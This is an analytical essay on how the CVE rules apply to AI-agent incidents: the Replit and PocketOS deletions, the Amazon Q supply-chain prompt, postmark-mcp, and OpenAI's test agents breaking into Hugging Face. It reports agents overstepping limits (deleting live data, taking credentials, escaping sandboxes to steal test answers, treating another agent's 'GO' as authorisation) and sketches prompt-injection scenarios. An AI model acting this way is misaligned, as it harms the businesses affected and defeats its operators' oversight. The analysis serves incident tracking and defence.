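The best argument for assigning a CVE number rests on rule 4.1.3, the CNA rule on insecure default settings, rather than on the agent's disobedience. The CVE Program warns in the same rule that these decisions can be complicated and may lead to more disputes than others. The current rules took effect only in August 2026, but a CNA that took up the Replit case today could apply them, because rule 2.1.5 protects only existing CVE assignments and records from later changes.

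CNAs must make a reasonable effort to understand a default, and should consider its documentation, what people generally know about it, and how the product is commonly used. SaaStr writes that it never expected its preview and its live app to share one database. A professional programmer might have checked, because keeping those databases separate is basic practice. But Replit's advertising featured an operations manager with no coding skills who had built software with Replit, and people like that had little reason to suspect that the database was shared.

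Rule 4.1.3.4 lets CNAs excuse a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. To decide whether the rule covered Replit's default, a CNA would have to read the documentation as it stood in July 2025. A sentence on a help page probably wouldn't be enough, since the default must also be widely known.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a partial precedent for treating an agent's default permissions as a vulnerability. It asks the user to confirm any command that isn't on a list of safe ones, and in early versions this list was too broad. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an advisory on the same flaw, calls this a "permissive default allowlist" and rates its severity 7.1, or high. However, reliably exploiting the flaw required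 getting untrusted content into the agent's context, and nothing suggests that this happened in Lemkin's case.

Such an attack on Replit might start with an app that another customer built for a sports club, where members write their own profiles. One member adds an instruction to their profile for any AI reading it to empty the database. The club secretary then asks the agent to find out why some profiles don't load. Because development and production share a database, the agent reads the live profiles, including that one, and may follow the instruction. A working demonstration would probably have qualified for a CVE number on much the same grounds as EchoLeak. Lemkin's experience shows only that the agent could delete the data, not that text planted by an attacker could make it do so.

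Replit could argue that Lemkin authorised all this, since he opened the account, set the agent to work, published the app and filled it with real data. But rule 4.1.3.5 exempts an authorised user's changes only if they move away from the default, and Lemkin had not switched on a shared database, because Replit apps came with one. Replit might argue that publishing the app was the change, because it turned a test database into a live one. That would help only if users commonly understood this effect or the documentation explained it well.

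Replit's later change of default gives some support to assigning a CVE ID. Under rule 4.1.3.6, CNAs should agree that there is a vulnerability if the supplier says so, or if the supplier changes a default "to address a Vulnerability". Masad's post linked the change to the deletion, but Replit's announcement presented separate databases as a safer way to vibe code, which reads more like a product improvement than a vulnerability fix. Treating every safer default as an admission of a vulnerability would also give suppliers a reason to keep unsafe defaults.

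A CNA could defend assigning a CVE number to the shared database, especially as the rules favour assignment in unclear cases. The number would cover only part of Lemkin's complaint, because even with separate databases the agent could have ignored the freeze and deleted the development copy. Lemkin reported on 20 July that it had broken a freeze again, seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce one. If the shared database had a CVE number, the incident would be a mixed case, in which a flaw exposed the live data and the agent deleted it unprompted.

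### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

There is better evidence for a similar deletion in 2026, because two companies that disagreed publicly agree on the main facts. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system.

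In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent ran into a problem with a login credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do this it needed a token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete live data. The agent sent Railway a single request, which deleted the production database and its backups within nine seconds.

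*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Mahmoud Abdelwahab for Railway, prints the same command and confirms that the token was valid. The two accounts conflict on token permissions and backups. Crane complains that Railway tokens could not be restricted, so each one gave access to everything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that Railway's process made it easiest to create one with more access than the job required. Crane also believed that the recent backups had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab explains that Railway kept separate copies off-site and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

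The deletion caused realised harm to other businesses, even though Railway eventually recovered all the data. The morning after the deletion was a Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails, and PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup.

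Why the agent deleted the data is as uncertain here as in Lemkin's case. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is again an explanation that a model generated afterwards because its user asked for one.

The PocketOS deletion is also an operational failure, because nobody attacked the company and Railway's system did what the token allowed, though it fits the category less well. An operational failure involves access that the agent was given, whereas Cursor's agent went looking for access. Crane had let it read files on the machine, and it found the token in one of them. Human intruders often use stray credentials to reach other systems, and the agent's doing so brings the case close to what US agencies call a control incident, a significant uninstructed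 action that breaches the operator's limits.

The argument about defaults also leads to a different result here. Three companies' products were involved: Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic the model and Railway the storage. Railway's product has two possible flaws. One is that its API deleted volumes immediately, while its dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab defends the old behaviour by saying that automated programs had always relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request. A CNA would probably accept this, because a delete command is expected to delete data.

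The other possible flaw is the token, and the case for calling it a vulnerability is stronger. Crane writes that he was never warned what the token could do and would never have stored it if he had known. But rule 4.1.3.5 weakens his case more than Lemkin's, because Lemkin never made a choice about the shared database. Crane created the token and left it in a file, and if Abdelwahab is right, he could have made a narrower one. A CNA would need to see the page where Crane created the token to decide whether its broad access was Railway's default or his choice.

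Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API. Its notice, *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), gives the agent's deletion as the reason and mentions "a runaway script" alongside overeager agents. The delay helps in both cases because it applies no matter what sent the request. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

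### What people cannot look up without a number

A CVE record can identify an affected product by date as well as by version, which is useful for cloud services. A record for Replit could have included the dates when the company stopped giving new apps a shared database and when it finished moving the old ones. Without a record, customers had to piece this together from Masad's announcement of the separation on X and SaaStr's report that Replit would migrate existing apps automatically. Someone who built an app in June 2025 and reopened it a year later would have had no entry to check it against.

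Railway's customers are better off, because its notice is dated (1 May 2026) and explains what changed. But they have to know the notice exists. The software that security teams use to compare their products with the CVE list won't find an entry in a supplier's news feed.

The deletions do have other identifiers. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the Replit case as Incident 1152 and the PocketOS case as Incident 1469. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the Replit case as AIR-2025-0061, in a catalogue that includes 92 failures without an attacker. These numbers make the cases easier to find, but they identify events rather than the underlying flaws. If a second Replit customer had lost data through the same shared database, that incident would have had its own number, but the flaw that caused both losses would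 still have had none.

Mistakes also last longer when there is no agreed record to correct. CNAs should update a CVE record that contains a material error, but nobody has that duty for a news story. Analytics India Magazine reported that there was no way to reverse the Replit deletion, repeating the agent's false claim as fact. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which the AI Incident Database files under the PocketOS case, dates that deletion to Friday 25 April. That Friday was the 24th, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

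A CVE number for Replit's database would have helped people who had apps on Replit, but it would not have warned Crane, who used different products. Both cases involved the same type of mistake, which was letting an agent that was working on a test system reach the live one. Other suppliers could learn from that, but people usually group such mistakes by the CWE types on CVE records, and these deletions have no CVE records. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Anyone checking whether that was the same mistake has to start with the news reports.

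## Malicious code in agent tools: Amazon Q and postmark-mcp

In July and September 2025, attackers put malicious code into Amazon Q and postmark-mcp, two tools that people use with AI agents. The Replit and PocketOS incidents had no attacker, but these were supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software before it reaches its users. Only the Amazon Q attack has a CVE number, although it apparently harmed nobody and the postmark-mcp attack probably exposed people's email.

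### Wiping instructions in Amazon's coding agent

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. On 17 July 2025, Amazon released version 1.84.0 of the extension, which contained an outsider's code. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which first reported the incident six days later, quotes the planted prompt, which told an agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" by deleting files and cloud resources. The hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

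The hacker got in through the process that builds the extension. The extension's code is in a public GitHub repository, where anyone can submit a pull request, or proposed change. CodeBuild, a service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, can build and test these changes automatically. In a bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS (2025) explains that a stranger's pull request could run code during the build and read an access token from the build machine's memory. The extension's token had overly broad permissions, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The hacker used it to add code to the repository, and the next release automatically included that code.

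Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* uses public GitHub records to reconstruct what followed. On 13 July, the hacker put the prompt in one file and changed a packaging script to fetch that file only when building a real release, so tests would not reveal it. The planted code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with every tool approved in advance and without asking the user anything. Amazon undid the script change late on 18 July and released a clean version, 1.85.0, a few hours later. The malicious version had been the current release for about 31 hours. Zenity Labs couldn't find the pull request that exposed the token, so the evidence for that step is Amazon's account.

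The agent never received the prompt. According to the CVE record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the planted code ran when the extension started, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the agent. This explains why AWS could say that the code failed to execute while the security company Wiz says it did execute on users' machines.

Corey Quinn, an AWS expert quoted by The Stack, objected that Amazon couldn't know that no customer was affected, because the prompt told the agent to log its deletions on the user's own machine. That would be a serious problem if the code had worked, but AWS reached its conclusion by inspecting the code, and the hacker also admitted that it wouldn't work, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025).

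The attack showed that an outsider could get instructions for an agent into an official release. It didn't show what the agent would have done with them, and the model might have refused. The OECD's incident monitor labels the case an AI incident in *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025). The label fits poorly with the OECD's definition, which requires harm, because the monitor's AI-generated explanation states that no damage occurred.

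Amazon, a CNA, assigned the CVE number itself. It reserved the number on 25 July, six days after releasing the clean version, and published the record on 30 July. The record names only the extension and classifies the problem as CWE-506, embedded malicious code. Its CVSS score is 4.0 under version 3.1 and 5.1 under version 4.0, both medium. These scores are for code that fails. If the code had been able to wipe a machine, high ratings for integrity and availability would have raised the version 3.1 score to at least 7.7.

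The CVE number was useful even though the code was harmless, because some people hadn't updated and still had version 1.84.0 installed. AWS wanted them to remove it, along with any copies that other developers had adapted.

### One line that copied every email

Companies use Postmark to email password resets, receipts and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on GitHub so that AI assistants could send email through Postmark. In September 2025, another developer copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Postmark had not published its server there and was not involved in the copy.

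The security company Koi found that postmark-mcp worked properly for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address Koi traced to the package's author. The author appeared to be a real software engineer in Paris with a history of legitimate projects. Koi asked for an explanation and got no reply, but the author deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed would still forward their email.

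An agent that used the package made a normal call to a tool for sending email. The tool's code added the extra recipient, and the model didn't need to read that code to use the tool. An ordinary program that used the same package would have leaked the same messages, so the model matters as little here as it did in the mcp-remote flaw. The Amazon attack differed because the hacker needed a model to read the prompt and act on it.

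Koi admits that its figures for the damage are guesses. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the package's author would have received 3,000 to 15,000 a day. But The Hacker News (2025) reports only 1,643 downloads in total, including the clean versions, and some downloads can be quick tests by developers or automated scans. Neither Koi nor Postmark names a victim. The malicious line worked, so some private email probably reached the author, but nobody has established whose or how much.

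All the clean versions came out within about two days, though Koi also writes as if users had relied on the package for months. A timeline by Snyk, another security company, dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September and version 1.0.18, the last one it lists, to 17 September.

The package has no CVE number, but it is in a public list of malicious packages. Its entry there, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September and marks every version from 1.0.16 as affected. Snyk's entry, *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), rates it critical and classifies it as CWE-506, the type Amazon chose for its CVE record.

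### Rules 4.1.7 and 4.1.8

Two rules in the CNA rulebook cover malicious code. Under rule 4.1.7, CNAs must not treat "general purpose deliberately malicious code" as a vulnerability. A virus that encrypts people's files does what its author wants, and there is no supplier to repair it. If every virus qualified, the CVE list would also fill with malware that other lists already track.

Rule 4.1.8 covers products that somebody has modified to become malicious, for example through trojan horses, backdoors or similar supply-chain compromises. CNAs *may* treat these as vulnerabilities, so the rule permits a CVE number, whereas rule 4.1.7 forbids one. The CVE Program's revision history lists no change to either rule since the edition that applied in mid-2025, so the current wording can be used to assess both cases.

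The Amazon case fits rule 4.1.8 well. Amazon made a legitimate product, an outsider altered it, and users could fix the problem by updating. But Amazon could have declined to assign a CVE number without breaking the rule, and it had the same choice with other flaws. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a working vulnerability in the same extension, and Amazon patched that vulnerability without issuing a CVE.

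Two more packages help show how much the rules explain. In November 2025, a worm spreading through npm infected the official MCP server of Postman, a developer tools company unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) records the server as a malicious package that steals tokens. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) covers mcp-server-postgres, which took a name close to that of an official database MCP server and sent out details of any machine that installed it.

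| Package | Who made it malicious | Rule that fits best | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension 1.84.0 | An outsider | 4.1.8 | CVE-2025-8217 |
| Postman's MCP server | A worm | 4.1.8 | None listed |
| postmark-mcp | Its own publisher | Probably 4.1.8 | None |
| mcp-server-postgres | Its own publisher | 4.1.7 | None listed |

The rules allow all four outcomes but explain only one, the lack of a CVE number for mcp-server-postgres (rule 4.1.7). Amazon's extension and Postman's server were both legitimate products that an attacker had altered, but Amazon's has a CVE number and Postman's apparently doesn't. Because the rule that covers them says "may", the result depends on whether a CNA decides to act.

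### A package that its own author turned

Rule 4.1.8 doesn't say who has to modify the product, although it seems to have been written with outsiders in mind, such as an attacker who breaks into a supplier's build system. postmark-mcp was harmless in version 1.0.15 and stole email in version 1.0.16, so on a plain reading it is a product modified to become malicious. It also fits the rule because its author took Postmark's legitimate code and added a backdoor.

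The argument for rule 4.1.7 is that the package was a fraud from the start. Postmark takes this view, describing a fake package that built trust over fifteen versions before the backdoor was added. If so, the clean versions were part of the deception and there was never an honest product to modify. Koi leaves open the possibility that a genuine developer turned malicious, perhaps because of money troubles. The two-day timeline rules out a long period of honest service, but it doesn't show what the author intended. Someone planning a theft might publish fifteen versions quickly to make the package look established, but someone fixing bugs in a new package might also release that many. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) concludes that the motive will probably never be known.

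This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer rule 4.1.8. A CNA can compare two versions of a package and see that one of them steals email, but it can't find out what the author was thinking on 15 September. The wording of rule 4.1.7 also supports this choice. The rulebook doesn't define "general purpose", but the phrase suggests malware that works wherever it runs. The line added to postmark-mcp worked only inside a tool for sending email through Postmark. The code in mcp-server-postgres, which ran on installation regardless of the package's purpose, is closer to what the rule describes.

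If rule 4.1.8 applies, a CNA could have given postmark-mcp a CVE number, and the reasons none did are probably practical. The supplier, who would normally decide first, was the thief, and Postmark had no flaw of its own to report. A finder could have gone to a CNA of last resort, but by the time Koi published its findings the package was no longer on npm, and within a day or so OSV had an entry listing the versions to remove. A CVE record would have helped mainly people whose software checks only CVE numbers.

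### Separate records for the release, the build flaw and the victims

Amazon used one CVE number for two problems. The CVE-2025-8217 record describes a bad release of the extension. In its bulletin on CodeBuild, AWS describes how the attacker extracted the token and then says it assigned CVE-2025-8217 "for this". The Stack followed the bulletin and called CVE-2025-8217 the CodeBuild vulnerability. Amazon's own documents support both uses, so two engineers could discuss the number and mean different problems.

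The two problems can be fixed independently, so the CNA rules favour separate CVE numbers. Updating the extension to 1.85.0 removes the planted code but doesn't change CodeBuild, and protecting CodeBuild's memory doesn't help someone who still has 1.84.0. The two problems also affect different people. AWS advised CodeBuild customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically and, in some cases, to replace their credentials. They wouldn't learn this from the CVE record, which doesn't mention CodeBuild or link to its bulletin.

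Amazon could argue that CodeBuild had no vulnerability of its own. According to its bulletin, the attack worked only where repository controls and token permissions were too loose, and code in a build can always reach whatever the build environment can reach. That would put the fault in a project's own settings, as may also be true of PocketOS's token. But AWS also added protection against reading the memory, which suggests that the service could have been safer. A CNA in doubt should have leaned towards assigning a second CVE number.

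The missing CVE number mattered again within weeks. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how its researchers took over another AWS repository in August 2025 through a different mistake in a project's CodeBuild settings. They could still read a token from memory because the protection added after the Amazon Q attack did not cover one process. They stopped there and told AWS, which fixed the settings within 48 hours. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) attributes the problem to individual projects, not to CodeBuild, and lists no CVE number. Rule 4.2.8 allows a CNA to cover an incomplete fix with either a new number or the existing one, but the original CodeBuild flaw had no CVE record of its own to extend.

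CISA lists exploitation of CVE-2025-8217 as "none", which is correct for the extension because the planted code never worked. But someone did exploit the weakness in the build process, and that weakness has no CVE record where CISA could report the exploitation.

Each victim needs a separate record because each has a different loss. Suppose a shop used postmark-mcp to send password resets, and the package's author used one of the copied messages to get into a customer's account. The shop's leak and the customer's loss would be separate incidents, with different dates and people to notify. Both records would have to link to the OSV entry to show that the incidents had the same cause. The registry's rules for merging and splitting entries would then determine whether it counts one event or several.

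A larger attack in March 2026 involved a long chain of this kind. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* summarises a report by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and treats supply-chain attacks as a category of agent risk. The attack began with a compromised build setup for Aqua Security's security scanner, Trivy. That gave the attacker a token for publishing LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models. The attacker then published two backdoored versions of LiteLLM, and people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in about three hours.

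A full account would need one record for Aqua Security's build setup, another for the two LiteLLM releases, and one for each organisation that suffered a loss. A company that finds stolen passwords in its logs might know only that it had installed an agent framework. It would need links between the records to trace the theft back to a security scanner it may never have used. According to Help Net Security, the attacker was an autonomous bot that needed no human direction after its launch, so the records would also have to list the attacker as an agent.

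## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: an agent failure that was also a breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers behind it, although nobody had told them to. The incident was both a security breach and a case of agents misbehaving, because the agents themselves were the intruders. The Replit and PocketOS deletions involved no intruder, and in the Amazon Q attack the intruder was a person.

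### The break-in and the two companies' accounts

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program to exploit, and the agent passes by retrieving a hidden answer, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet. For the test, it also turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure everything the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to a research model that the company never meant to release, and a smaller part to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

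By 8 July, agents had got past the controls on internet access. Some were stuck on their tasks, so they looked online for the solutions and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. From 11 to 13 July, they used leaked user credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into its production systems.

OpenAI lists the effects in a separate technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, collected credentials for several internal services, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took a 731 MB private file from a user's account and copied some private data into public datasets. One agent edited a private repository, but the edit never reached the live service.

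*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. If so, the theft was unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had the right flag. They had read ExploitGym's published code and believed the grader would also check how they had found the flag, but OpenAI's version didn't.

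Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. By then the company had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the breach to law enforcement. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

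OpenAI noticed the agents' activity on 19 July only because of an alert about its own network, where agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It stopped the test, restricted access to the research model and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now also requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

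The two accounts agree on the main events but aren't fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later postmortem. The matching credentials are stronger evidence than this agreement. Hugging Face had also published its first description of the attack before either company knew that OpenAI was involved.

### An intrusion for Hugging Face, a runaway test for OpenAI

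For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion, because OpenAI's agents got into its servers without permission and took private data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent may matter to the police, but Hugging Face still needed to replace the stolen credentials and make much the same repairs as it would have if the intruder had been a criminal gang.

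For OpenAI, the same events were an agent failure, because it had asked its agents to attack the programs in the test and they attacked another company. Some of the agents' reasoning shows that this was not simple confusion about where the test ended. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Others read about the attack on a message board the agents had improvised and refused to take part. This reasoning is better evidence than the Replit agent's talk of panic because the models produced it while they were working, but it doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

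OpenAI attributes the incident partly to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the harness and instructions from its public ChatGPT product, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An incident record that lists only the research model would therefore omit a large part of the cause.

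The incident is a mixed case because the agents chose to exploit flaws in Hugging Face's software. OpenAI could have learned this a few weeks earlier, when its agents compromised one of its own systems, but it treated that incident mainly as a security problem.

The system was Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. OpenAI used it to supply its agents with tools. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing Artifactory, and they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity took Artifactory offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported the flaw to the supplier. OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

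Those repairs were the right security response to a vulnerability, but they didn't change how the agents behaved. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders of the July response didn't understand what this meant. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that agent behaviour can take forms that "do not always fit neatly" into safety or security categories. It is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop a run.

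### Which of the flaws have CVE numbers

JFrog, the company that found the mcp-remote flaw, supplies Artifactory. According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), OpenAI's models had found previously unknown flaws in copies of Artifactory that customers run themselves, and JFrog fixed them for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the fixed version.

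The vulnerability records look like those for any other product. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), an entry on the site of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an authentication weakness in Artifactory that an attacker could use to gain extra privileges. It lists the affected versions, a CWE type and a severity score of 8.8 (high). A company that runs Artifactory can act on the entry without knowing about OpenAI's test.

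It is harder to tell which CVE numbers belong to the incident. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* lists three records, published on 27 July, that credit OpenAI researchers with reporting the flaws. At the time, neither company had confirmed that the agents had used these flaws. OpenAI's technical report identifies one Artifactory flaw by number, CVE-2026-66384, but agents used it in a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents also exploited a Linux flaw on OpenAI's systems, CVE-2026-53362, which was already public. OpenAI says neither attack contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face.

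One government advisory does link the flaws to the incident. NCSC-NL, the Dutch cybersecurity centre, lists OpenAI's statement about the incident among the references in its notice *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026). A security team that starts from the notice can therefore learn that agents may have used such flaws.

Neither Hugging Face's disclosure nor OpenAI's timeline gives CVE numbers for the flaws in Hugging Face's own software. These flaws seem to qualify, because they let an outsider run code on Hugging Face's servers. As with EchoLeak, users had no update to install, but the case for a number is stronger here because real parties lost data and Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

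Under Rule 4.2.10 of the CNA rulebook, CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. This applies to both the research model and the setup in which OpenAI tested it.

| Where the flaw or failure was | Could the public use it? | CVE number |
|---|---|---|
| JFrog's Artifactory | Yes | Several, but their role in the break-in is mostly unconfirmed |
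| Linux | Yes | CVE-2026-53362, used only inside OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's dataset processing | Yes, as an online service | None given |
| OpenAI's test setup | No | None, under rule 4.2.10 |
| OpenAI's research model | No | None, under rule 4.2.10 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear-cut because customers can use the model, but not the version with reduced safeguards used in the test. A CNA would probably treat that version as a private product. Even if it didn't, it would be unlikely to call a model's poor judgement a vulnerability.

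The rule makes sense for the purpose of the CVE list. Nobody outside OpenAI could have been running the research model, so nobody outside needed to check for it. However, the rule is based on the assumption that the people at risk from a product are those who can obtain it. That holds for the invoicing program in Leeds, but an agent that can reach the internet may harm people who have never heard of it. Even if Hugging Face had checked every product it owned against the CVE list, it would have found nothing about the system that was about to attack it.

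### What the US agencies mean by a control incident

Three US agencies have since introduced a term for what went wrong on OpenAI's side, "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the current US administration's name for all AI. The term appears in ten voluntary practices for incidents that occur while a company is training or evaluating agents, which the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October 2026.

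The National Law Review reports that a control incident is defined as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, but the operator must have imposed them to set the limits of the task or to keep humans in charge. A control near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

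Unlike the OECD's definition of an AI incident, the definition doesn't require harm to anyone. OpenAI's agents could have met it on 8 July by getting onto the internet, three days before they broke into Hugging Face.

Its reference to explicit or implicit policies resembles the second half of the CVE definition. But a CNA assigning a CVE number looks for a security policy that a product is supposed to uphold, while the policy in a control incident can simply be the operator's own limits on a task. An instruction not to touch certain files could therefore count, even if no software enforces it.

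The agencies separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents by the AI system's role. In a control incident the AI system causes the problem, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or the information in it. The agencies' examples of control incidents include agents that move physical machinery without permission, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions, so a control incident need not involve a computer break-in.

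The two terms can overlap, as the agencies acknowledge for agents that compromise somebody else's system. The overlap may be wider, because the definition of *security incident* in NIST's glossary covers any violation of security policies or acceptable use policies and doesn't mention an attacker. An agent that ignores its operator's rules could therefore also qualify. The newer term is still useful because it directs investigators to the agent's conduct, when they might otherwise stop after finding the flaw it used.

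The other condition is that the action was uninstructed, meaning that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an agent acts on a prompt injection, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because the attacker gave the instruction. They treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model the same way.

EchoLeak is therefore not a control incident. Copilot was looking for secrets because the researchers' email told it to.

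The Replit deletion was probably an agent failure. The agent was the source of the harm, Lemkin had told it to change nothing, and losing a live database for a day is significant. It is unclear who the operator was, since Replit ran the agent and Lemkin gave it orders. If the operator was Replit, Lemkin's instruction was not the operator's policy, but the deletion would still have broken an implicit policy against destroying live data.

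The Hugging Face case fits the definition best, because the agents broke through controls that OpenAI had built to keep them inside the test. In one episode that needs more thought, an agent planning to run code on Hugging Face's systems paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

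The instruction to that agent came from a second agent, not from its operator. Since the definition covers "one or more" agents, it is more sensible to treat the group as the source and ask whether anyone outside it gave the order, which nobody did at Hugging Face. One could argue that the second agent was an adversarial source, which would make the first agent's action instructed and put it outside the definition. But any group of agents could then turn a control incident into something else by giving one another orders.

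### The case for and against a narrow definition

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies' practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. By the executive's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of these cases affected an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

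The executive has two more specific complaints. The first is that leaving out prompt injection means a company whose agent is hijacked by an attacker has not had a control incident, however bad the result. The second is that the practices recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, but not the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts on other people's systems. A victim would have records of this account and token activity, and they are harder for an agent to tamper with because the system that receives its requests creates them.

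The complaint about victims is only partly fair. Under the practices, companies should notify anyone whose systems their agents compromised, even if those systems were just a step towards another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. Victims also have other guidance. Hugging Face already knew how to handle an intrusion, and it closed the flaws and replaced its credentials before it heard from OpenAI.

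On 16 July, Hugging Face did not know where the attack had come from, which model was behind the agents, or whether a person was directing them. A victim can usually establish that it was the target, but the evidence that nobody ordered the attack is in the operator's logs. For several days, only OpenAI could have identified a control incident, and it had not noticed one. Any catalogue that uses the term "control incident" needs to let the victim file a report first and leave open whether anyone ordered the attack, especially as disclosure can take months.

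One good reason to leave out prompt injection is the guidance's intended audience. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA described the guidance as particularly for companies' unreleased agents that run with reduced safeguards. In a closed test, the main worry is what the agent will do by itself, because outsiders have few chances to plant text for it to read.

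Another reason is that the remedies differ, and few of those for a control incident would help with a hijacked email assistant. After a prompt injection, investigators look for the attacker and for how the text got in. After a control incident, the company has to find out why the agent left its task. The practices therefore call for preserving the model's weights and reasoning logs and checking similar agents for the same behaviour. They also recommend repairing the training without accidentally rewarding the behaviour or teaching the model to hide it.

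A narrow definition also makes incident counts easier to interpret. If a company reported 20 control incidents in a year and 15 of them were prompt injections, the total would reflect how many attackers it had more than how often its agents broke their limits.

The line will not always be easy to draw. Suppose an email to the invoicing agent in Leeds contains a hidden instruction to forward one patient's bill. The practice's security software blocks the agent's first attempt, so the agent turns the software off and sends the bill. The attacker never mentioned the security software. Since the definition is about actions, an investigator could treat forwarding the bill as instructed and disabling the software as uninstructed, which would make this another mixed case. But an investigator who had to choose one cause for the whole incident would probably blame the email.

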